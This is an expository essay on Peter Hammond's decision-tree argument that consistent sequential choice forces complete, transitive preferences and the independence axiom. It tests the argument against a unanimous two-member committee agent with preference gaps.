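# Must a consistent agent have complete preferences? Hammond's decision-tree argument and committee agents

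## Decision trees, preference gaps and agents made of several members

In decision theory, an agent has complete preferences when, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Completeness is one of the axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. Most writers assume it, but in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) the economist Peter Hammond tried to derive it, arguing that an agent whose behaviour is consistent, in a precise sense, across every possible sequence of decisions must have complete preferences.

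Hammond's result is a problem for an agent that has several aims and no settled way of trading them off against each other. Suppose the agent prefers one option to another only when the first is better by every one of its aims. For many pairs of options, it will then neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them, so it must violate at least one of Hammond's conditions. The main question here is which condition it should violate and what it would lose by doing so.

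### Decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of successive branching points that lead to consequences. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, a later restatement of his theory, distinguishes three kinds of branching point. At a decision node, the agent chooses the branch. At a chance node, a random process with known odds, such as a roulette wheel, selects it. At an event node, the branch depends on an uncertain fact without specified odds, such as which horse will win a race.

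Suppose a grower has apples to sell. At the first decision node, she can sell today for 10 or enter a ballot for a place in a cold store. The ballot is a chance node, where she wins with probability 1/2. If she loses, she sells for 8. If she wins, she reaches a second decision node, where she can sign a fixed-price contract worth 13 or wait until spring. Waiting leads to an event node. If a late frost ruins other growers' blossom, the price of her apples rises to 20. If there is no frost, they sell for 6.

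A plan is a full specification of what to choose at every decision node, including nodes that the plan itself would never reach. The grower has four plans, since she has two choices at each of two nodes. The feasible set, written F(T) for a tree T, contains all the consequences, lotteries included, that some plan would bring about. Here it has only three members:

- 10 for certain;
- an even chance of 13 or 8;
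- an even chance of 8 or the frost gamble (20 with a frost, 6 without).

Two of the four plans lead to the first of these. They differ only in what the grower would do if she won a ballot she never enters.

Hammond computes feasible sets backwards from the tips of the tree. At a decision node he combines the feasible sets of the branches, and at a chance node he mixes the branches according to their probabilities. If one chance node follows another, he multiplies the probabilities and treats the result as a single lottery. Any node also begins a smaller tree. The one that begins at the grower's second decision node has two feasible consequences, 13 for certain and the frost gamble. It will matter later whether she should choose there exactly as she would if she had started there.

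Finally, the choice set C(F) contains the options the agent is willing to take when offered the set F in a single choice. It may contain several options, but Hammond requires it to have at least one, quoting the economist Kenneth Arrow: "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." If doing nothing is possible, it counts as an option in F.

### Orderings, independence and expected utility

A preference relation is an ordering if it is complete and transitive. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. An agent with an ordering can rank all its options in a single list, with ties allowed, and choose from any finite set by taking an option ranked highest.

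Lotteries bring in a further condition, the independence axiom. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change how the agent ranks them. In symbols, for any X, Y and Z and any probability p above 0 and below 1,

X is at least as good as Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z.

Suppose the grower prefers the contract at 13 to the frost gamble. By independence, she also prefers a ballot that gives winners the contract and losers 8 to one that gives winners the frost gamble and losers 8.

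An expected-utility maximiser attaches a number u(x) to each consequence x and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If the grower's utility equals the money she receives, the ballot followed by the contract has an expected utility of 10.5, so she prefers it to selling today for 10. A more cautious grower might have the utility function u(x) = −1/x. For her, the same option has an expected utility of about −0.101, which is lower than the −0.100 from selling today, so she sells. Both are expected-utility maximisers, since the theory restricts the structure of an agent's preferences but not its tastes.

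*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) lists the usual axioms from which expected utility follows for lotteries with finitely many outcomes: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Completeness is the hardest of the four to observe in what an agent does.

### Ties and preference gaps

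An agent that prefers neither X nor Y might be indifferent between them, in which case they tie. Or it might be unable to compare them, as Gustafsson supposes of someone choosing between an apple and an orange, in which case it has a preference gap. Observing a single choice between X and Y isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, because in both the agent is willing to take either.

A preference gap remains when either option is improved slightly, whereas any improvement to one option breaks a tie. Most people are indifferent between two tickets for equally good seats at the same concert, and would prefer whichever came with a free coffee. But someone who has no preference between a job near their family and a more interesting job abroad will probably still have none if the job abroad pays another hundred pounds a year.

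Gustafsson explains why the distinction between ties and gaps needs a test of this sort. If we relabel all the ties of an agent that satisfies expected utility theory as gaps, its preferences become incomplete, but it is no easier to exploit. Without some further difference between ties and gaps, completeness would have no practical content. He therefore makes insensitivity to slight worsening part of his definition of a gap.

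Lederman (2023), however, notes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that defenders of incomplete preferences generally expect a large enough improvement to one option to produce a preference. For example, a salary ten times higher might well settle the choice about the job abroad.

### A committee with two members

A committee agent consists of several expected-utility maximisers, its members, and prefers X to Y exactly when every member does. The members might be people on a board, the different values of one person, or different utility functions between which a person is undecided. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) interpret a set of utility functions in this last way, as a person's lack of confidence in their own tastes, perhaps because they have not had time to think them through.

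The committee used from here on has two members and faces four options, each written as (member 1's utility, member 2's utility):

A = (4, 1), A-minus = (3, 0), B = (1, 4), B-minus = (0, 3).

A-minus is a slightly worse version of A, and B-minus a slightly worse version of B. The four options make six pairs.

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A-minus | 4 > 3 | 1 > 0 | prefers A |
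| B and B-minus | 1 > 0 | 4 > 3 | prefers B |
| A and B | 4 > 1 | 1 < 4 | gap |
| A and B-minus | 4 > 0 | 1 < 3 | gap |
| A-minus and B | 3 > 1 | 0 < 4 | gap |
| A-minus and B-minus | 3 > 0 | 0 < 3 | gap |

The small-improvement test shows that these are gaps, not ties. The committee has no preference between A-minus and B, and it still has none when A-minus is improved to A, though both members prefer A to A-minus. The gap between A and B also has a measurable width. If both members' utility from B rises by t, B becomes (1 + t, 4 + t). Member 1 prefers the improved B only when 1 + t exceeds 4, so the committee prefers it once t is greater than 3. If A and B were tied, any t above zero would be enough.

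The committee's preferences are incomplete but transitive, because if every member prefers X to Y and Y to Z, every member prefers X to Z. They also satisfy independence. If X and Y are each mixed with the same Z, so that each keeps probability p, the difference between their expected utilities for each member is multiplied by p and keeps its sign. No member's ranking changes, so the committee's preference, or lack of one, doesn't change either.

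Many agents with incomplete preferences can be modelled as committees. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that, under a technical condition on the range of prizes, any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms can be represented by a set of utility functions, one for each committee member. Their version of unanimity is slightly weaker, because the committee prefers an option if one member does and the others are indifferent, but the two versions agree on the four options here.

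A committee can also remove its preference gaps by giving each member a fixed weight and maximising the weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, A and B each total 5 and tie, while A-minus and B-minus each total 3, so B beats A-minus. With a weight of 0.7 on member 1 and 0.3 on member 2, even A-minus (2.1) beats B (1.9). Either way, the committee becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. But choosing the weights is a substantive commitment, because the zero point and unit of each member's utility scale are arbitrary and so the members' preferences don't determine the weights.

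The simplest rule for the unanimous committee is to accept any undominated option, meaning one with no available alternative that every member prefers. Under this rule, the committee will take A or B when offered all four options at once, and will take either option when offered a pair with a preference gap.

Hammond defines preference by choices from pairs, and if the agent is willing to take either option, he counts them as tied. On this definition preferences between pairs are automatically complete, and every gap shows up as a tie. Three pairwise choices together distinguish a gap from a true tie. The committee is willing to take either of A-minus and B, and either of B and A. If these were true ties, transitivity would make A-minus and A tie too, yet between those two the committee will take only A. So when Hammond's theorem concludes that preferences form an ordering, transitivity excludes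 the committee, since completeness already follows from his definition.

### Why anyone wanted an argument for completeness

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought every axiom misdescribes real people to some degree, but he found this one hard to accept even as an ideal. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed. She might decline to name the exact odds at which she would switch, and Aumann asked whether it is rational to force her to.

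He also showed that an agent with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that gives X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. The equal-weight sum is such a function for the unanimous committee. It correctly puts A (5) above A-minus (3), but it also puts B (5) above A-minus, although the committee has no preference between those two.

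An agent can always choose and still lack an ordering, as the three pairwise choices above show. A common defence of the axiom, that people have to choose in the end and so their behaviour will always favour something, is therefore not enough. A serious argument has to be based on how choices fit together, most obviously when one choice leads to another.

Economists had already begun to study such sequences for other reasons. In the mid-1950s Robert Strotz described a consumer who plans her spending over time and later wants to change the plan, though she has learned nothing new. She can bind herself in advance or choose the best plan that she will actually carry out. Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* (1968) taught many students to draw decision trees and solve them from the tips backwards. Raiffa also used multi-stage choices to defend the independence axiom against its critics.

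Hammond's papers of 1976 and 1977 took up Strotz's problem of changing tastes and asked when an agent's behaviour in a decision tree can be described without mentioning the tree's shape. His 1988 paper added chance and event nodes, which let him argue for independence as well as an ordering. It opens with the idea that acts are valued by their consequences, which Hammond called an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" (quoted in Levi 2012, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*). If such a modest premise implies completeness with little added, Aumann's doubt about completeness is mistaken.

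The argument matters to philosophers because it bears on whether some values are incomparable. Hammond's 2022 paper explicitly excludes preferences that leave consequences incomparable, and cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on incomparability. If he is right, someone who still cannot rank two careers, even roughly, after reflecting as long as she likes is making some kind of mistake. Economists have a more practical interest, since an ordering and the other axioms let them describe an agent by a single utility function instead of a set of them. Hammond himself complained in *Rationality in Economics* that rationality in decision theory had become little more than a test of structural consistency, and one so demanding that it might be of little practical use.

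A further doubt is whether a theorem about behaviour has any bearing on deliberation. When a summary of the 1988 paper, also titled *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, a commenter objected that the result shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete, not that someone weighing up her options ought to have complete preferences. The objection is fair, and the post's author accepted it, but it applies only to gaps that make no difference to what the agent does. A committee that acts on its gaps, taking either A-minus or B but never A-minus when A is on offer, behaves in a way that no complete ordering can reproduce.

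## Hammond's assumptions and why they force an ordering

To derive preferences from behaviour, a theorem must first describe behaviour without assuming preferences. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) restated the assumptions of his 1988 paper and described behaviour by a rule, β. For each decision node n of each tree T, β(T, n) is the set of moves the agent is willing to make at n. At the grower's second decision node, for instance, it might contain signing the contract, waiting until spring, or both. Hammond calls β a behaviour norm because in that paper he is mainly interested in the moves an ethical theory would recommend.

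### Conditions on behaviour

Hammond places four conditions on the rule:

- Every finite tree: the rule covers every decision node of every finite tree that anyone could build from the consequences under discussion.
- Something is always chosen: β(T, n) contains at least one move.
- Subtree consistency: the agent is willing to make the same moves at n whether n lies inside a larger tree or the tree that begins at n is all there is.
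- Hammond's consequentialism: if two trees have the same feasible set, the agent's behaviour allows the same consequences in both.

Hammond counts only three axioms because he treats a fourth assumption, that the agent must choose something, as part of the definition of a behaviour rule. A fifth, the reduction of compound lotteries, isn't on his list because it enters through how he calculates feasible sets.

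Hammond's domain of decision trees is very wide, excluding only branches with zero probability. He argues that a theory covering only some trees would be no help with other kinds of problems, and that a complete theory should deal even with purely hypothetical ones.

Hammond describes subtree consistency as "almost tautological" because an agent that has reached a node can affect only the rest of the tree, so any different recommendation it started with no longer matters. He makes an exception for an agent that earlier resolved to act in a certain way and cares about keeping its resolution. In that case, he thinks, keeping or breaking the resolution should count among the consequences. The argument is open to doubt because an agent may have reasons that don't come from its remaining options. Much of the later dispute about the theorem concerns subtree consistency.

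On its own, subtree consistency rules out very little. Hammond notes in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that even a naive agent satisfies it. A naive agent's tastes change over time and it plans without allowing for this, so it often sets out to do one thing and ends up doing another. It is still subtree consistent, because its choice at each node depends only on the part of the tree that remains. According to Hammond, such an agent usually violates his consequentialism.

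To state that condition exactly, let Φ(T) be the set of consequences that the agent's behaviour allows in the tree T. Like the feasible set, Φ(T) is calculated backwards from the tips, but it includes only the branches that the agent is willing to take at each decision node. Suppose the grower is willing to enter the ballot but not to sell today, and that if she wins she is willing either to sign the contract or to wait. Then Φ(T) contains an even chance of 13 or 8, and an even chance of 8 or the frost gamble, but not 10 for certain. Φ(T) includes the result of every combination of moves that the agent is willing to make one at a time, even if the agent would have rejected the combination as a whole.

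Hammond's consequentialism is then the condition that

if F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′).

A single choice from a set F is a tree whose feasible set is F. So the condition implies that Φ(T) = C(F(T)) for every tree T. What the agent would accept in single choices therefore determines what its behaviour can lead to in any sequence of choices.

In his 2022 paper, Hammond shows what the condition prohibits with an example that the statistician Leonard Savage used to explain how preferences can be mistaken. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Yet if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. In one decision tree, he chooses between the two versions of the car at the dealer's. In another, he buys the car and then decides whether to add a radio. The feasible set is the same in both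 trees, but he ends up with a radio only in the first.

Hammond acknowledges that this goes further than the idea that acts matter only for their consequences. Savage's definition of an act, by its consequences in each state of the world, describes a single choice. Someone could accept that definition and still choose differently when the same consequences are spread over a sequence of decisions. Hammond adds that a decision tree's shape matters only if it changes which consequences are available. According to Levi, Hammond thinks disputes about ordering and independence could largely be resolved by working out what consequentialism implies for sequential decisions. But while Hammond could fairly call the hypothesis about single acts almost unquestioned, the theorem needs the stronger one about trees.

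In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen split Hammond's stronger hypothesis into two conditions. The first applies to agents that commit to a whole plan at the outset, and requires them to judge plans by their consequences alone. The second applies to agents that move through the tree one decision at a time, and requires their choice at the start to agree with the choice they would have made among whole plans. An agent that expects its tastes to change might accept the first condition and reject the second, since it knows that it won't carry out some of the plans that look best now.

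### Where reduction comes in

Hammond assumes reduction when he multiplies the probabilities of successive chance nodes to find the feasible set. Suppose the cold store fills its last place by two draws, and the grower must win both, with an even chance in each. She sells her apples for 13 if she gets the place and for 8 if she doesn't. On his calculation, she faces a single lottery with a one-in-four chance of 13. One draw with a one-in-four chance would give the same feasible set, so Hammond's consequentialism requires her to treat the two arrangements alike.

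An agent might reasonably care about the difference, perhaps because it thinks everyone should have an equal chance at each stage. Hammond would answer that the stages then belong in the description of the consequences. The calculation still commits anyone who uses it to a view about compound lotteries before any axiom about behaviour is applied.

### Two uses of the word "consequentialism"

The economist Mark Machina and many others use "consequentialism" to mean subtree consistency. An agent can satisfy this condition without satisfying Hammond's, and vice versa.

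Suppose a guest, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest slice of cake on offer. Given a small, a medium and a large slice, he takes the medium, but given only the small and the medium, he takes the small. Now suppose his host first asks whether he wants the large slice and, if he declines, lets him choose between the other two.

If the guest satisfies subtree consistency, then once he has declined the large slice he ignores it and takes the small one. Whatever he does at the start, he never ends up with the medium slice, which he would have taken in a single choice from all three, so he violates Hammond's consequentialism. Alternatively, he might decline the large slice because he wants the medium one, and then take it. He gets the same slice as he would in a single choice, so in this tree he does what Hammond's consequentialism requires. But he violates subtree consistency, because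 he would have taken the small slice if he had been offered only the small and medium ones from the start.

Hammond sometimes merges the two conditions. In another restatement, he requires a single choice function to account for the results of behaviour in every finite tree, "including any continuation decision tree", which is the part of a tree that remains from some node onwards. Under this requirement, the guest who remembers the large slice violates consequentialism as well, because at the later node he takes something he wouldn't choose from the two slices still available. The proof of the theorem needs only this merged condition.

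In moral philosophy, "consequentialism" has a third meaning, the doctrine that only the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. According to Hammond, Elizabeth Anscombe used the word in 1958 for a view she wanted to criticise. Amartya Sen objected that such a view ignores rights and who does what to whom, and that even a very broad description of consequences would leave some of this out. Hammond responds by broadening the description until it includes everything that matters. He accepts that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies a domain of consequences, and he would prefer people to argue about what belongs in that domain.

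Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, follows Hammond on this point and gives an example of how broadly a consequence can be defined. You are determined to leave an argument with your friend Barbara and must decide whether to slam the door. You want to slam it if she would have started shouting had you stayed, and to leave quietly if she wouldn't have. If a consequence includes only what people actually do, your preferences aren't consequentialist, because they depend on something that never happens. They become consequentialist if each consequence also includes what Barbara would have done.

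The polite guest could use the same defence and say that "the medium slice, with a larger one left for the others" is a different consequence from "the medium slice, when it was the largest". He can then rank all his options in a single list and satisfy both conditions. This richer description of consequences makes Hammond's consequentialism easier to accept, but it makes the unrestricted domain harder to understand. The theorem requires the guest's behaviour to be defined for every finite tree, including trees in which he can have the medium slice with a larger one left for the others, even though there was never a larger one. Hammond is willing to include hypothetical problems, but these situations couldn't arise.

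### How the 2022 version builds in subtree consistency

In his later restatement, Hammond no longer lists subtree consistency as an axiom. He supposes that at each node of a tree, the agent forms a plan, or a set of equally acceptable plans, for the part of the tree that remains. It can revise the plan at the next node, so only the first move of each plan has any effect. Hammond uses these first moves to define the agent's "actual behaviour rule". At each node, the agent is willing to make any move that begins one of its plans there.

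Hammond remarks that planned behaviour is typically dynamically inconsistent, meaning that later plans are not simply the remaining parts of the original one. He considers this irrelevant because actual behaviour "will be dynamically consistent by construction". By "dynamically consistent" he here means subtree consistent, so an agent that abandons its plan at every node still qualifies, as long as what it does at each node depends only on the remaining tree.

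The plans an agent may have at node n depend only on the tree from n onwards, not on what it planned earlier or which options it turned down, so subtree consistency is part of the definition of an actual behaviour rule. The guest who takes the medium slice because he declined the large one has no such rule, unless declining it becomes part of the consequences. The 2022 theorem has fewer axioms than the 1988 one, but its conclusion is no harder to avoid.

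In work he was still developing, Hammond gives a reason for letting plans change, which is that decision trees can be "enlivened", meaning that options the agent didn't foresee appear along the way. An agent that could never depart from its original plan would miss opportunities. This is a good reason to permit revision, but the theorem concerns trees in which nothing unforeseen happens. Also, permitting an agent to revise its plan is weaker than requiring it to ignore the plan.

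The rest of the 2022 theory uses the notion of regret. For each feasible set F, some consequences may be regrettable, but never all of them, and C(F) consists of those that are not. Regret here means recognising a mistake that was apparent in advance. Someone who takes a sensible gamble and loses has nothing to regret in this sense. Hammond calls a family of preferences between pairs "prerational" if some choice function that agrees with them on pairs, and some behaviour rule, satisfy the following equation at every node n of every finite tree:

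consequences that behaviour allows from n onwards = C(feasible set from n onwards).

Hammond requires only that some rule satisfy the equation, not that the agent try to avoid regret. He proves that such a rule exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the independence axiom and a related principle for uncertain events.

### The proof

For any two options X and Y in a finite set F, we can construct a tree with two decision nodes. At the root, the agent can take any other member of F, which ends the tree, or move to a second node, n, where it chooses between X and Y.

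The feasible set of the whole tree is F, so by Hammond's consequentialism the agent's behaviour in the tree allows exactly the members of C(F). From n onwards the feasible set is {X, Y}. By subtree consistency, the agent chooses at n as if X and Y had always been its only options, so its behaviour from n onwards allows exactly the members of C({X, Y}). Two properties of the choice sets follow.

*Contraction* means that if X is in C(F), then X is also in C({X, Y}). It holds because the agent can reach X only through n. If the agent's behaviour in the whole tree allows X, the agent must be willing to move to n and then take X. The options it is willing to take at n are C({X, Y}), so X is in that set.

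*Expansion* is the condition that if X is in C(F) and Y is in C({X, Y}), then Y is in C(F). Since X is in C(F), the agent is willing to move to n. Once there, it is willing to take Y. Its behaviour in the whole tree therefore allows Y, so Y is in C(F).

These are pairwise versions of two properties of choice that Sen called alpha and beta. They are usually axioms, which a reader can accept or reject directly, but Hammond derives them from assumptions about decision trees.

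As before, let "X is at least as good as Y" mean that the agent is willing to take X when offered the pair. The agent must be willing to take something from {X, Y}, so X is at least as good as Y, or Y is at least as good as X, or both. This proves completeness without using subtree consistency or Hammond's consequentialism.

The argument for transitivity is a little longer. Suppose X is at least as good as Y, Y is at least as good as Z, and the agent can choose among all three. It must be willing to take at least one of them.

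- If it is willing to take Z, then it is also willing to take Y, by expansion, because Y is at least as good as Z.
- If it is willing to take Y, then it is also willing to take X, by expansion again, because X is at least as good as Y.

Wherever we start, X is in C({X, Y, Z}). By contraction, X is also in C({X, Z}), so X is at least as good as Z.

The same properties imply that the agent chooses exactly the highest-ranked options from larger sets too. By contraction, anything in C(F) is at least as good as every other member of F. Conversely, suppose X is at least as good as every other member of F. C(F) contains some option W. If W isn't X, expansion puts X in C(F) too, because X is at least as good as W.

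### What transitivity rules out

The most familiar failure of transitivity is a cycle. Suppose a commuter would take only the train when offered the train or the bus, only the bus when offered the bus or the car, and only the car when offered the car or the train. When all three are available, she must be willing to take one of them. If she is willing to take the train, contraction implies that she is also willing to take it when the car is the only alternative, but in that case she would take only the car. The bus and the car lead to similar contradictions. Contraction and the need to choose something are therefore enough to rule out her pattern of choices, and expansion isn't needed.

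Expansion is needed to make ties transitive. In an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce, a man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, beginning with one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube each time until the last cup has five. The man can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is willing to take either. If being willing to take either counts as a tie, and ties are transitive, the first cup ties with the last, even though he prefers the first. Hammond accepts that his theorem excludes preferences of the kind Luce studied.

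The coffee drinker can compare sweet coffee with less sweet coffee, but he can't taste small differences in sweetness. So people who find some values incomparable aren't the only ones who can violate transitivity. Transitivity requires any agent that is willing to take either of two options to treat them alike in every comparison with a third.

The proof so far uses only some of Hammond's assumptions. Its trees contain no chance nodes, except perhaps a single draw at the end if an option is a lottery, so no probabilities need multiplying. The argument does not use reduction until it reaches independence. For any three options, proving transitivity takes only three trees, one for each option, in which the agent can take that option immediately or go on to choose between the other two. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion by limiting the domain must exclude trees as simple as these.

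In trees without chance nodes, Hammond's assumptions require nothing beyond an ordering, because an agent with any ordering can satisfy them. Suppose that at each decision node the agent is willing to make any move that keeps at least one of its highest-ranked feasible options within reach. After such a move, the best options still available are as good as the best that were available before, so the agent always ends up with one of the best members of the original feasible set. Which member it ends up with may depend on how it chooses among ties, but the set of possibilities doesn't depend on the shape of the tree.

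### Is completeness proved or assumed?

Earlier theories took a preference ordering as an axiom, but Hammond writes that his own "proves that behaviour must reveal such an ordering". His 1992 paper begins by asking why a society should have an ordering at all, instead of incomplete preferences like those behind the Pareto rule, which ranks one option above another when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. He observes that few critics of expected utility had rejected the ordering, and names Isaac Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld and Truman Bewley as notable exceptions. Thirty years later he listed completeness and transitivity together as the first implication of his theorem, and took this to exclude options that an agent cannot compare.

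Yet the completeness part of that implication comes from how Hammond defines preference. In the 2022 paper, he calls an agent indifferent between two options if neither is regrettable in a choice between them, so a preference gap counts as indifference.

Regret in Hammond's sense doesn't distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a true tie. Suppose someone can't rank the job near their family against the more interesting job abroad. Whichever they take, they need not have made a mistake that was apparent in advance, so neither job is regrettable. The same is true if the jobs are equally good. Hammond explains why a behaviour rule may allow several moves by comparing it to the way economic theory lets consumers be indifferent between several options. This suggests that willingness to take either option always means a tie, but he gives no argument for that.

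Perea, by contrast, assumes that for each set of beliefs a player has a complete and transitive ranking of strategies, and asks what it would mean for that ranking to depend only on consequences. On this approach, consequentialism restricts an ordering that the player already has. The view that only consequences matter doesn't create an ordering, since someone may hold it and still be unable to compare two careers.

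In Hammond's defence, he doesn't need the disputed interpretation. The committee's choices among A, A-minus and B violate transitivity even if we describe them only by what the committee is willing to take. If an agent satisfies transitivity and is willing to take either X or Y, it must refuse Y once X is improved, however slightly.

A tie behaves that way, but a preference gap does not. Hammond assumes completeness in the thin sense that the agent will take at least one of any two options. His assumptions also imply completeness in a fuller sense, that no pair of options shows the insensitivity to small improvements that marks a gap. But this fuller completeness follows from transitivity, and Hammond obscures this by treating the exclusion of incomparable options as if it came from completeness alone.

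Hammond allows behaviour to include several acceptable moves at a node. If he had required exactly one, no agent could show itself willing to take either of two options, so a gap could not show up in behaviour. Expansion would then add no constraint, and contraction alone would produce an ordering without ties. Because he allows several moves, a gap can show up, and expansion excludes it.

Expansion would be hard to dispute if willingness to take either of X and Y always reflected a tie. Y would then be just as good as X, so if X were good enough to take from F, Y would be too. But if the willingness reflects a gap, Y may be worse than some third option even though X isn't. Suppose the person who would take either the job near their family or the job abroad is also offered the job abroad with another hundred pounds a year. From these three, they would accept the job near their family or the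 better-paid job abroad, but not the original job abroad, which is plainly worse than the better-paid one. Expansion would require them to accept the original job abroad as well, which would be absurd. A committee that decides by unanimity is in the same position.

Hammond derives expansion from the behaviour of an agent moving through a tree, so a defender of preference gaps can't simply reject it as a rule that makes sense only for ties, as they could if it were one of his axioms. The person with the two job prospects must either choose in some trees in a way that depends on options no longer available, or get different results when the same options come in a different order, or deny that a theory of rational choice has to cover every tree.

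## What chance adds to the proof: independence and expected utility

Hammond first worked out his argument for an ordering in trees where only the agent moves. In an interview with Philippe Mongin, Hammond (2019) recalled realising in 1980, on his way to a conference in Caen, that the same idea, applied to trees with chance nodes, would imply the independence axiom. The extension adds no new condition on behaviour, but it does rely on the reduction of compound lotteries.

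### A choice that depends on chance

Suppose chance leads with probability p (0 < p < 1) to a decision node n, where the agent chooses between X and Y, and otherwise to Z, which ends the tree. Hammond's argument then takes four steps.

1. From n onwards the feasible set is {X, Y}. By subtree consistency, the agent chooses at n as if the tree began there, so it is willing to take X exactly when X is in C({X, Y}).
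2. The agent has no other decision to make. Its behaviour in the whole tree therefore allows pX + (1 − p)Z exactly when it is willing to take X at n.
3. The feasible set of the whole tree is the pair pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z. By Hammond's consequentialism, the agent's behaviour in the tree allows exactly what it would accept in a single choice from that pair.
4. So the agent would accept pX + (1 − p)Z from the pair exactly when it would accept X from {X, Y}. Because Hammond defines "at least as good as" by what the agent accepts from pairs, this is the independence axiom.

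Hammond uses reduction at step 3, where he writes the results of the two plans as single lotteries. Suppose the grower has already entered the ballot for the cold store, and the chance of a late frost, based on long records, is one in four. If she plans to wait after a win, she faces a two-stage gamble, which Hammond multiplies out into one lottery with probability 1/8 of 20, 3/8 of 6 and 1/2 of 8. If she cared about the stages themselves, that lottery would not be the same option to her as the gamble in the tree, and the argument would fail at this step.

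When X, Y and Z are all certain, there are no probabilities to multiply, but Step 3 still implies that it makes no difference whether the agent chooses before or after chance has moved. Suppose the grower would sign the contract after winning the draw, but would tell the store to keep her apples until spring if it asked for binding instructions before the draw. The feasible set is the same in both cases, so she violates Hammond's assumptions.

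The committee agent passes this test. Let p be 1/2 and let Z give each member a utility of 2. If the choice at n is between A-minus (3, 0) and B (1, 4), the committee is willing to take either. If it chose before the draw, its options would be (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 3). Member 1 prefers the first and member 2 the second, so the committee is still willing to take either. If the choice at n is between A and A-minus, the committee takes only A. Before the draw, the options would be (3, 1.5) and (2.5, 1), and it would take only the first. Mixing the options with Z doesn't change any member's ranking, so the same options remain undominated.

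The result also holds if the committee has more than two options at n. The committee can break Hammond's assumptions only in a tree with at least two decision nodes.

### Do ordering and independence depend on the same requirements?

Hammond derives an ordering and independence from the same assumptions, which suggests that anyone who rejects one conclusion must be ready to give up the argument for the other. In *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, Cubitt (1996) also defined preferences by choices and derived both principles from restrictions on sequential choice, but he found that different restrictions support each principle.

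The two proofs suggest how this could be. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) defines separability, another name for subtree consistency, as independence of history and of outcomes the agent can no longer reach. In the tree for independence, the agent at n must ignore Z, which chance has ruled out, while in the trees for transitivity it must ignore an option it turned down. Hammond's consequentialism makes the order of choice and chance irrelevant in the proof of independence, but makes two successive choices equivalent to one in the proof of transitivity.

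An agent might accept the requirements on chance but reject those on its own earlier choices, or the other way round. Machina, for example, takes an ordering for granted but rejects independence. Hammond interprets him as doing this by treating the rest of a decision tree differently from the same tree faced from the start, though he allows that this may be a misinterpretation.

Hammond told Mongin he had two worries about this. If the rest of a tree is a special case when chance is involved, he saw no reason why it shouldn't also be one in trees without chance, and then his argument for an ordering would fail. He also worried that, for every decision it faced, an agent would have to ask what came before, including any resolutions it had made.

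The first worry is a good reason for Machina not to rely on Hammond's proof of an ordering. But it doesn't follow that the two kinds of tree must be treated alike. We can learn something about an agent's aims from the options it turned down, but not from the outcomes it lost in a draw. A committee could therefore reasonably ignore lost draws and still take account of its own refusals. Someone who thinks risks already run should matter would not agree that lost draws can be ignored.

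Hammond is sometimes modest about what the argument shows. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, he accepts that it does not "really justify" maximising expected utility. He thinks it shows that defenders of other theories have to explain how an agent should make a sequence of decisions, not just a single choice. That is a fair demand to make of defenders of preference gaps.

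### Events without known odds

A proof of the same form also works when an uncertain event, rather than a draw with known odds, decides whether the agent reaches n. A later chapter, *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, follows Cubitt in examining how far the principle this proof establishes, along with ordering and independence, can be derived from axioms about behaviour in trees.

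Suppose a rival fruit farm may close, and nobody can put odds on it. If it closes, the grower will be able to choose between the contract for 13 and waiting for a frost. If it stays open, she will sell for 8. Her two plans lead to "13 if the farm closes, 8 if not" and "the frost gamble if the farm closes, 8 if not". By subtree consistency, she chooses after the closure as she would if she started there, knowing that the farm had closed. By Hammond's consequentialism, she must be willing to choose the corresponding plan in advance. For any event E, and any X, Y and Z,

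"X if E, otherwise Z" is at least as good as "Y if E, otherwise Z" exactly when X is at least as good as Y given E.

This is a version of the sure-thing principle, which Savage introduced. The agent has one preference relation for each event it might learn has occurred. Hammond describes the result of a plan as a list of lotteries, one for each state of the world, rather than as a single lottery. A roulette wheel that spins before the event therefore counts as equivalent to one that spins after it. This assumption has the same role here as reduction has in the proof of independence.

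A committee satisfies this principle too, even if its members disagree about how likely E is. Suppose member 1 gives E a probability of 0.9 and member 2 gives it 0.2, and Z is again worth 2 to each. With A if E and Z otherwise, their expected utilities are 3.8 and 1.8. With A-minus in place of A, they are 2.9 and 1.6. Both members prefer the plan with A, just as both would prefer A to A-minus if they knew E had happened. Multiplying by a member's probability for E shrinks the difference in utility between A and A-minus, but doesn't change its sign unless that probability is zero.

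### Why every probability must be positive

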